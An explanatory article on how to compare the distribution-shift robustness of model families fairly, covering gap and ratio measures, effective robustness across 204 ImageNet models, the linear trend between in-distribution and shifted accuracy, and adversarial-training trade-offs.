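# Comparing the robustness of model families at equal in-distribution accuracy

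## Why raw robustness scores cannot be compared directly

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs differ from the data it learned from. For example, an image classifier that recognises dogs in clear daylight is robust to fog if it still recognises them in fog. Researchers often ask whether one model family is more robust than another, where a family is a group of models that share an architecture, a training objective or a source of training data. They cannot tell from scores on unfamiliar data alone, since some models do well on unfamiliar data only because they do well on all data.

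### Test sets, shifts and ways of training

Developers fit a model to a training set, a collection of examples with known answers, and then test it on a separate test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. It is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy when the test set comes from the same source as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy when the test set comes from a different source but has the same labels. The difference between the two sets of data is a distribution shift. Much of the research on robustness uses two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet (1,000 classes) and the smaller CIFAR-10 (ten classes).

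A shift is natural if nobody altered the images or texts. For example, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, which they treated as ImageNet's source, and repeated the original selection procedure as closely as they could. Yet classifiers lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures. A shift is synthetic if researchers modified existing data for the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's test pictures at five severity levels each.

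Developers pre-train many models on a large general dataset, then fine-tune them on data from a particular task. They can also skip fine-tuning and use a model zero-shot, meaning without training it on the task's own examples. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, can classify ImageNet pictures this way. For zero-shot models, it is not obvious which test set counts as in-distribution.

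### Stretching the accuracy scale

A one-point gain in accuracy removes a larger share of a model's errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of all errors. Researchers who compare models across a wide range of accuracies therefore stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, usually with one of two functions.

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit is Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies. An accuracy of 0.80 becomes ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39 on the logit scale and 0.84 on the probit scale. An accuracy of 0.50 becomes 0 on both. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) explains that a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range, and reports much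 better linear fits after rescaling accuracies this way.

The usual measure of such a fit is R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the data accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line, and an R² of 0 means the line predicts no better than the average.

### Two models, two winners

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% in-distribution (ID) and 75% out-of-distribution (OOD), while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B's OOD score is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for A. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. They call ID accuracy a confounder because it differs between the models and also affects the OOD score.

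Both rankings are useful. B is the better choice for classifying these exact shifted images, because it makes 24 mistakes per hundred and A makes 25. But someone who wants to know which design withstands the shift has more reason to look at A.

One simple remedy is to compare the gap, ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, which is 5 points for A and 14 for B. Another is the ratio, OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, which is 0.94 for A and 0.84 for B. A third, Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error, divides a model's gap by the gap of a fixed reference model, so it would also favour A. All three agree for these particular numbers, but they disagree and mislead when the models being compared have very different accuracies.

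Suppose a shift lowers every model's accuracy by half a unit on the probit scale, so that no model is more robust than any other in this sense.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.4 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 9.0% | 11.0 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 | 0.98 |

The gap is small at low accuracy, where there is little accuracy left to lose, widens in the middle and shrinks again near the top. The ratio rises with accuracy throughout. An equal loss in probits is only one possible definition of equal robustness, but it is a reasonable starting point because Recht and colleagues found that the accuracies of real classifiers fall close to a straight line on that scale.

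### The gap

Real models show the same distortion. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues measured a gap between the old and new test sets of 12.5 points for an older method with 85.6% ID accuracy and 2.9 points for the best network, which had 98.4%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both test sets. A reader who saw only the gaps might think the newer architecture was especially resistant to the shift, when accuracy on both test sets had been rising together across the whole field.

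On ImageNet, a classifier built on Fisher vectors, a technique from before the era of deep networks, got 35.1% of the original test pictures right and had a gap of 11.0 points. The deep network ResNet-152 got 78.3% right and had a gap of 11.3 points. Judged by the gap alone, the Fisher vector classifier is slightly more robust, even though it was less than half as accurate.

The floor is even clearer on ImageNet-A, a harder test set of pictures chosen because the network ResNet-50 had misclassified them. In the results collected for *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022), AlexNet, an early deep network, scores 56.5% on ImageNet and 1.8% on ImageNet-A. The later ResNet-34 scores 73.3% and 1.9%. The two networks do almost equally badly on ImageNet-A, but the gap between ResNet-34's two scores is about 17 points wider because its ImageNet accuracy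 is about 17 points higher.

### The ratio

Feuer and colleagues themselves used the ratio, dividing a model's average accuracy over several shifted test sets by its ImageNet accuracy. They counted a model as robust if the ratio was at least 90% and the model was also accurate to begin with. Among networks trained only on ImageNet's pictures, the ratio for natural shifts rises with accuracy, from 0.27 for a model with 37% ID accuracy to 0.32 for AlexNet and 0.42 for ResNet-34. No classifier below 75% accuracy reached 90%. Requiring a minimum ratio therefore also requires, to some extent, a minimum accuracy.

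Base accuracy cannot explain every difference in their results. One version of CLIP had an ImageNet accuracy of about 76%, close to ResNet-34's, but its ratio of 0.94 was very different from ResNet-34's.

At chance accuracy, the ratio fails in the opposite direction. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that an untrained model guessing at random is as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones, so its ratio is a perfect 1. The paper therefore checks that two networks have comparable clean accuracies before comparing their ratios.

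Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give a less extreme case from tissue classification. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 are both relative losses of 16.7%. But chance is 0.50, so the weaker model has lost all of its advantage over chance, while the stronger one has lost 35.2%. They propose dividing the loss by performance above chance instead. This corrects for chance in two-class tasks, but chance is only 0.1% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the correction changes almost nothing there and the climb in the table above remains.

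The ratio is still in use. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to object detectors, programs that locate and name the things in a picture, and describes it as "independent of absolute performance", but also reports that it rises roughly in a straight line with accuracy. The paper concludes that detectors built on convolutional networks are less robust than those built on transformers, unless fine-tuned. Base accuracy alone does not explain this difference on pixelated pictures, where a convolutional detector with a clean score of 45.4 kept 22% of it and a transformer-based one with 46.6 kept 56%. These two detectors differ in more than architecture, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap.

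### Relative corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich saw the problem early and tried to design around it. For each corruption they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. This is raw OOD performance, rescaled so that a hard corruption does not swamp an easy one. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures:

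relative corruption error = Σ (E_corrupted − E_clean) / Σ (E_corrupted, AlexNet − E_clean, AlexNet)

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mean corruption error rose from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains in robustness were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements" and that robustness in itself had barely changed.

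Relative error is a gap divided by a constant, so it has the same faults as the gap. Under Gaussian noise, a random speckle, AlexNet's error rises by about 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. ResNet-50's rises by about 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%, which gives it a relative error of 104. Yet ResNet-50 still recognises about 29% of the noisy pictures, and AlexNet only about 11%. AlexNet's error rises less partly because it had fewer correct answers to lose. If a corruption reduced both networks to guessing, ResNet-50's relative error would be about 135, and the excess over AlexNet's 100 would come entirely from ResNet-50's lower starting error.

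The floor does not explain every bad score. On elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the picture, AlexNet's error was only 64.6%, and ResNet-50's relative error was still 146. Comparisons between models with nearly equal clean accuracy are better evidence of a difference in robustness than the progression from AlexNet to later models, because they need little correction for clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, has a clean error one point lower (22.9%), but its mean corruption error is 68.2, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones.

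### Counting only what the model could already do

Another remedy is to drop every item that a model fails under normal conditions. One analysis in *XYEval* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to misleading advice, keeps only the tasks that an agent solves without the advice and reports the share it fails with the advice. This removes failures that the advice did not cause, and it is a sensible way to describe a single agent.

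Scoring each agent only on the tasks it has already solved makes agents hard to compare, because each is scored on a different set of tasks. A strong agent's set includes hard tasks that a weak agent never solved. Taori and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier work on video, which scored classifiers on neighbouring frames only where they had labelled the central frame correctly. A more accurate classifier is still more likely to label the neighbouring frames correctly, so the score still depends on accuracy.

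### When the credit goes to the wrong cause

People who claim that one model family is safer than another usually also imply a reason. If transformers do better than convolutional networks in fog, a carmaker may conclude that it should switch to transformers. But if the transformers in the test did better only because they were more accurate in general, a better-trained convolutional network would have done as well, and a small, less accurate transformer will not provide the protection the carmaker expects. Taori and colleagues tested ImageNet models and found that changing the architecture did little for robustness beyond the improvement expected from higher standard accuracy.

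Mismatched comparisons can also make a safety measure look worse than it is. *VanillaBench* (2026) examines models trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of models trained to resist one common class of attack is on average 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 7.59 points below that of ordinary models with the same architecture. Over a third of the apparent loss in accuracy from the defence therefore came from using weaker architectures.

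Robustness is also closely tied to task performance in language models. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions from six datasets, each written in 24 variants with changes such as paraphrases and added noise. They measured how often a model gave the same answer to all 24 variants. Task performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and they infer that apparent robustness mostly reflects competence at the task. However, each data point is one model on one dataset, and the datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, so much of the fit must come from differences between easy and hard tasks. The fit is weaker evidence about how two models compare on the same task. On one reading-comprehension dataset, two OpenAI models whose performance differed by one point gave consistent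 answers on 78% and 56% of the questions.

A difference like that doesn't show in the overall trend, but it is obvious when the models being compared perform nearly equally. Exact matches are rare, so most families have to be compared across a range of accuracies. This requires knowing how well an ordinary model with ID accuracy x does on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues estimated this baseline, β(x), from a large group of standard models, and defined a model's effective robustness as its OOD accuracy minus β(x).

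## Effective robustness: 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues designed effective robustness so that ordinary ImageNet classifiers would all score about zero, however accurate they were.

### The baseline curve

The researchers converted both accuracies of each ordinary model to the logit scale and fitted a straight line. On the original scale the line becomes a curve, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes as

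β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here x is ID accuracy, w and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) reverses the logit. In symbols, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Suppose w = 1 and b = −0.7. Subtracting 0.7 on the logit scale cuts a model's odds of a correct answer roughly in half. The imaginary Model A has an ID accuracy of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. The curve predicts odds of about 2 to 1 under the shift, or β(0.80) ≈ 0.665. Model A scores 75%, so its ρ is about +8.5 points. Model B has an ID accuracy of 90%, and β(0.90) ≈ 0.817. It scores 76%, so its ρ is about −5.7 points. A does better under the shift than an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would, and B does worse.

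The gap shrinks towards the top of this curve, as in the earlier example of equal probit losses. An ordinary model loses about 17 points at 60% ID accuracy but only 1 point at 99%, and ρ is zero in both cases.

A model with a ρ of zero is about as fragile as other models of the same accuracy, so it can still be very fragile. Taori and colleagues used natural test sets whose labels people had checked. They cite evidence that humans do about equally well on ImageNet's original test set and on ImageNetV2, the replication by Recht and colleagues. A perfectly robust classifier would therefore have no gap between its accuracy on the two sets, and its ρ would equal the whole gap of an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy.

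Their other measure, relative robustness, is for interventions, meaning changes to a model or its training that should make it more robust. If an intervention turns model f into model f′, then

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

This requires an original model to compare with. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked which model should be the original when the intervention is a new architecture. There is no obvious answer, so comparisons between model families usually have to rely on ρ.

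### Models, test sets and fits

The testbed covers 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Taori and colleagues count 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data than usual (these add up to 194, and the paper does not explain the other 10). The standard models range from AlexNet to the much later EfficientNet. Their developers used only the usual ImageNet training set and took no special steps to make them robust.

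The fit includes only the standard models, because the robust models would pull the curve upwards and hide part of their advantage. Other papers use different baselines. For example, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the probit scale and a different set of models trained from scratch for each experiment. Values of ρ from two papers are therefore comparable only if their baselines are comparable.

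Seven of the test conditions are natural shifts. Four of these compare ImageNet with pictures that someone collected in a different way:

| Shifted test set | Pictures | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New pictures chosen by ImageNet's original procedure | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes, 113 shared classes | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames, 30 broad classes | 0.95 |
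| YTBB-Robust | Single video frames, 24 broad classes | 0.83 |

When the shifted test set has fewer classes than ImageNet, ID accuracy is computed only on the matching ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues suggest that the looser fit on YTBB-Robust may be due to the poor match between its categories and ImageNet's, and to the small size of the video test sets. Size cannot explain why YTBB-Robust fits worse than ImageNet-Vid-Robust, because YTBB-Robust is larger, with 2,530 images to 1,109.

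Two more shifts use the same videos to test whether a model's answers stay correct from frame to frame. The seventh is ImageNet-A, where a single line did not fit, so Taori and colleagues used two. This worried the NeurIPS reviewer, who asked what people should do if a future dataset did not follow a line either. Another reviewer replied that people should look at their results before fitting anything, and that a bad fit might signal an interesting new benchmark.

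### Architecture

Years of new designs raised ID accuracy by more than 26 points but left ρ on ImageNetV2 almost unchanged. AlexNet has an ID accuracy of 56.5% and a ρ of −0.3 points. VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, has 71.6% and −0.3. ResNet-152 has 78.3% and +0.3, and EfficientNet-B5 has 83.1% and +0.2.

This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because these same networks determine the curve, so their average ρ has to be near zero. The small spread is more informative. Every standard network in the published results is within about one point of the curve, so no design stands out.

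The results include four ResNet-50s that different groups trained in the ordinary way. Their ρ values are −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31, a range of about one point. A one-point difference between two individual networks is therefore poor evidence that one architecture is more robust than the other.

### More training data

Some models trained on more data lie clearly above the curve. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has a ρ of 2.1 points. A ResNeXt network trained on a billion Instagram images has a ρ of 1.5, and three versions of other sizes have between 1.3 and 1.6, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain this. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which also used 300 million images from Google's JFT-300M dataset, has 1.1.

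However, a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection has a ρ of −0.23. Five networks from Google's Big Transfer project, pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 classes, all have negative values, the lowest being −1.35. If a wide range of classes were enough to make a model robust, these networks' negative values would be hard to reconcile with the ResNet-152's +2.1.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. An ordinary model as accurate as EfficientNet-L2 would be expected to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and EfficientNet-L2 loses 7.5. The extra data and different training method together removed about an eighth of the expected drop.

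The effect is far larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where ρ reaches 29.1 points. But Taori and colleagues did not know how many drawings and paintings the Instagram collection contained. If it contained many, these models had already been trained on the kind of image that was meant to be new to them in the test.

To test whether quantity alone matters, the researchers trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. This changed the networks' accuracy but not their ρ on ImageNetV2. More data of the same kind seems to move a model along the curve without lifting it above it. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from diverse data, though they allow that it may only begin with datasets larger than ImageNet. No experiment in the paper increased diversity while keeping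 quantity fixed, so the role of diversity is still an inference.

### Synthetic robustness seldom carries over

Taori and colleagues also asked whether models that do unusually well under synthetic shifts do unusually well under natural ones. They computed each non-standard model's ρ under both kinds of shift and measured the correlation. The correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for the average over image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

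The link was stronger for some pairs of tests. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.61 with robustness on the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Among individual corruptions, robustness to one version of the brightness test had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2. Despite this correlation, a ResNet-50 trained on brightened pictures was about as robust on ImageNetV2 (ρ = −0.28) as an ordinary ResNet-50.

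Training on JPEG-compressed images looked more promising. On the single frames of YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained this way had a ρ of +5.4 and a τ of +6.3, so it did better than expected from its ID accuracy and better than it did without this training. But its ρ on ImageNetV2 was −0.2, so a researcher who had tested it only on YTBB-Robust would have wrongly thought it robust in general.

### Adversarial training: when ρ and τ disagree

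Developers use adversarial training to protect models against attacks. At each training step, a program makes the small changes to the images that most increase the model's error. The model then learns from the altered images.

The two frame-to-frame tests resemble these attacks because a model's score depends on the worst of many small changes. Each test pairs a central video frame with up to 20 neighbouring frames that people judged similar, and a model fails if it gets any of these neighbours wrong. The ID accuracy is the model's accuracy on the central frames.

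Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Their average τ, which Taori and colleagues report for ResNet-50 models, was negative on both datasets (−8.5 and −0.7). The opposite signs are not explained by which models were averaged, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50s alone had an average ρ of +4.3 and +3.9.

Both results can be true because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. It follows from the definitions that

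τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc_ID(f′)) − β(acc_ID(f))]

The change in OOD accuracy is the change in effective robustness plus the change in the accuracy the curve predicts. If the original ResNet-50 was on the curve, adversarial training raised its effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by 4.3 points but lowered its predicted accuracy by about 12.8 points, so its OOD accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

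The drop in accuracy is just as clear on ImageNet itself. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of the test pictures right. Of two versions trained against attacks that change each pixel slightly, one gets 62.4% right and the other, trained against larger changes, gets 47.9%.

A useful intervention therefore needs both numbers to be positive. If ρ is positive but τ is negative, the altered model is more robust than its accuracy suggests, but the original would still classify shaky video better. The result is still scientifically interesting because it shows that training can lift a model above the curve, and the intervention could become useful if someone found a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. If only τ is positive, the user gains no more than from any other method that raises ID accuracy by the same amount, such as using a larger network.

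Adversarial training did achieve positive ρ and τ on ImageNet-R, where one network that also included denoising layers had a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7. But on ImageNetV2, most adversarially trained models were within about half a point of the curve.

### Backgrounds and spurious features

Adversarial training may even make models less robust to some natural shifts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that it makes models depend more on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. For example, a model that relies on grassy backgrounds to recognise cows may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

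They analysed a simple linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. They proved that the loss under attack depends only on the model's ordinary prediction error and on the attack's size ε multiplied by a norm (a measure of overall size) of the model's weights. When the attack is limited by its Euclidean length, the norm is also Euclidean, and a model can reduce it by spreading its weight over more features. For example, a weight of 1 on a single feature has norm 1, but four weights of 0.25 have norm 0.5. The model therefore gains protection by using spurious features as well as core ones.

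This incentive mostly disappears if the attack can change every feature by up to ε at once. The relevant norm is then the sum of the weights' absolute values, which spreading weight across features does not reduce. For this kind of attack, Moayeri and colleagues found extra reliance on spurious features only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones.

They then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks, including ObjectNet, and found that the classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did. The effect was larger for models trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length, as the theory predicts. This greater sensitivity to backgrounds is better evidence than a low score on ObjectNet, which could reflect the lower general accuracy of adversarially trained models. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*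 (2026) revisits this trade-off with training data in which 95% of the examples follow a spurious correlation, and a balanced test set where the correlation no longer helps.

### Does resistance to attack survive a shift?

Among the CIFAR-10 models in *RobustBench* (2020), a public collection of models that resist attacks, those with higher accuracy under attack also tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on shifted pictures. They often had higher ordinary ID accuracy too, so this correlation does not show that they are more robust at equal ID accuracy.

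In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied whether protection against attacks still works when the pictures come from a different source. They attacked 706 adversarially trained models on both ID and shifted pictures. Ordinary models can't provide a baseline curve for accuracy under attack because, as Miller and colleagues point out, they usually have little or no resistance to attack. Among adversarially trained models, however, Li and colleagues found a linear relationship between accuracy under attack on ID pictures and on shifted pictures, with an R² above 0.9 for most shifts. They could then define an adversarial version of ρ that uses accuracy under attack in place of ordinary accuracy.

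Three of their CIFAR-10 models show how far the two versions can diverge (all values are percentages or percentage points):

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ρ | ID accuracy under attack | OOD accuracy under attack | Adversarial ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | −1.1 | 49.4 | 30.2 | +0.2 |
| VR, a defence against unforeseen attacks | 72.9 | 56.4 | +0.5 | 48.9 | 31.4 | +1.7 |
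| CARD-Deck, a defence against corruptions | 96.5 | 83.5 | +5.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – |

CARD-Deck has the highest ρ of the three but almost no resistance to attack. Compared with common adversarial training, VR has a higher ρ on both versions and is 1.2 points more accurate under attack on shifted images, but its ordinary OOD accuracy is 8.2 points lower. Whether VR is an improvement depends on whether the user expects attacks.

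Most of the techniques that Li and colleagues tried produced little or no adversarial ρ under shifts in the pictures. They also extended their fitted lines and estimated that a model with perfect ID accuracy under attack would score 66% on shifted pictures for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. These ceilings depend on fitting the lines to raw percentages, because a rising line on the logit scale always reaches 100% OOD accuracy when ID accuracy reaches 100%. Their best CIFAR-10 model scored 70.7% under attack, so the data provide little evidence about what happens near 100%.

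### Newer collections of models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models. They measured OOD robustness as the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, averaged over five sets of renditions, sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. Compared with ordinary training of the same networks, adversarial training raised this ratio and lowered ID accuracy. The ratio normally falls when accuracy falls, so this bias in the measure cannot explain the rise. The result supports a positive ρ on such pictures but does not show a positive τ, because the ratio can rise even when OOD accuracy falls.

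Hesse and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes models rely more on shape and less on texture. This may be why it helps on sketches and renditions, which keep an object's shape but change its texture, and helps little on ImageNetV2's ordinary photographs.

They found that training on more data improved most of the qualities they measured, including accuracy. That agrees with the more favourable results of Taori and colleagues, but here the ratio is biased in the same direction as the finding, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may be due to higher accuracy.

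Two other studies suggest that architecture matters more under synthetic shifts than it did on ImageNetV2. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson et al., 2022) trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Under several corruptions, such as added noise, the two without residual connections (shortcuts that let information skip layers) had higher effective robustness than a ResNet. The differences shrank when all three were trained on artificially varied images, so the advantage depended on the training method as well as the architecture.

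*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts such as snow or a cartoon style at gradually increasing strength. Larger models did better, partly because of their higher in-distribution accuracy. But VMamba, a newer architecture, outperformed both transformers and convolutional networks at comparable ImageNet accuracy.

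## The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Effective robustness is only useful if ordinary models lie close to a common curve. Recht and colleagues found such a curve in 2019 while studying whether years of tuning on the same test images had made published accuracies too high.

### The rebuilt test sets

Developers try many designs and keep those that score well on the standard test set, so their models may gradually become fitted to its pictures. If that had happened, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy on new pictures, because they followed the most trials. Recht and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where later models generally lost less. The ranking also changed little on ImageNet. ResNet-152 came 21st and AlexNet 64th on both test sets, and PNASNet, the best model on the original set, came third on the new one.

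The accuracies also followed straight lines. In percentages, these were

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The ImageNet line predicts 66.7% accuracy for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%. Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test set corresponds to more than a point on the new one.

Sampling error cannot explain the drops on ImageNet, because it is only about one point with 10,000 pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

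An earlier report on the CIFAR-10 experiment, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), shows how harder pictures could produce a linear trend. If the two test sets mix easy and hard pictures in different proportions, and models' accuracy on the hard pictures is a linear function of their accuracy on the easy ones, then their accuracy on one test set is a linear function of their accuracy on the other. The report offers this as an illustration, since real test sets contain many more than two kinds of picture.

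### More than 3,000 models

Recht and colleagues studied rebuilt test sets and mostly convolutional networks, so the trend might have been specific to those test sets and models. Miller and colleagues tested it much more widely and called it "accuracy on the line". They trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy on the probit scale.

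| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with CIFAR-10's labels | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
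| YCB-Objects, computer-rendered household objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW, satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite pictures from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

The FMoW result is especially useful because a satellite-image classifier would meet this shift in practice. OOD accuracy on FMoW is measured as accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. The trend was weaker for wildlife photographs (iWildCam) and absent for tissue samples from a new hospital (Camelyon17).

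Model families can still differ slightly when R² is high, especially when the models cover a wide range of accuracies. A straight line fit to the unscaled ImageNetV2 data has an R² of 0.988, yet one model is 4.4 points away from it. On the probit scale, R² is 0.998 and the largest deviation is 1 point.

### What moves a model along the line

For anyone comparing model families, the most important finding concerns the ordinary ways of making a model more accurate. Miller and colleagues took models trained on CIFAR-10 and varied one thing at a time:

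- They changed the model's size, its regularisation (penalties that discourage overly complex solutions) and the settings of the training algorithm.
- They tested networks after every pass through the training data, so that the same network appeared at many stages of training.
- They trained models on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of the training pictures.

Each change altered in-distribution accuracy, but the models stayed on the previously fitted line, with an R² of 0.99 in all three experiments. The same happened on CINIC-10, foggy images, YCB-Objects and FMoW.

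A network that is larger, trained for longer, or trained on more images from the same source can therefore be more accurate on shifted images without being more robust. Because these changes don't change the linear trend, researchers can also match networks' in-distribution accuracy by stopping training early or using smaller training sets.

*CNS-Bench* measures the effect of model size with a partial correlation between the number of parameters and OOD accuracy, which removes the part of the relationship that ID accuracy explains. For DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, the partial correlation was −0.358, so at equal ID accuracy the larger models tended to do slightly worse. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same correction to language models, removing the effect of in-domain performance before testing whether models that do well on one OOD test also do well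 on another. Without this correction, general ability would make almost any two tests look related.

Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line. ImageNet models used zero-shot on the same pictures followed a separate line, with accuracy on the old and rebuilt test sets closer to equal. This suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop. The zero-shot models still lost some accuracy, so the rebuilt test sets also seem to be harder for current methods.

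### What older theory predicts

Older theory gives little reason to expect a line. Its typical result is a bound on the difference between the two accuracies:

|acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d(D, D′) measures the distance between the original data D and the shifted data D′. If the distance is 0.15, a model with 80% ID accuracy can have any OOD accuracy from 65% to 95%, and a model with 85% can have anything from 70% to 100%, so the bound does not determine which model will do better under the shift.

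Such a bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when it forces OOD accuracy to be close to ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues observed OOD accuracies that were far from ID accuracy but still predictable to within about a point, so they looked for a simple setting in which they could prove that a linear trend appears.

### A Gaussian model of the trend

Their model has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers, x. The examples of one class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on the point μ, and those of the other class follow one centred on −μ. The standard deviation is σ in every direction. The shift changes the centres and the spread:

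μ′ = α · μ + η · Δ  and  σ′ = γ · σ

The factor α changes the distance between the classes, and γ changes the amount of noise. The remaining term moves the centre by a distance η in a random direction Δ.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. Let θ be the list of weights and ‖θ‖ its length. For an example of class +1, the total follows a bell curve with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The classifier is right when the total is positive, so its accuracy on the probit scale is

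Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Putting the shifted centre and spread into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (η/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. The last term depends on how closely the weights point in the direction of the random move. When there are many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so the term is small. Theorem 1 makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

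|Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)| ≤ (η/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the error term is zero. An ID accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives about 1.15, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%. An ID accuracy of 80% gives an OOD accuracy of about 72%.

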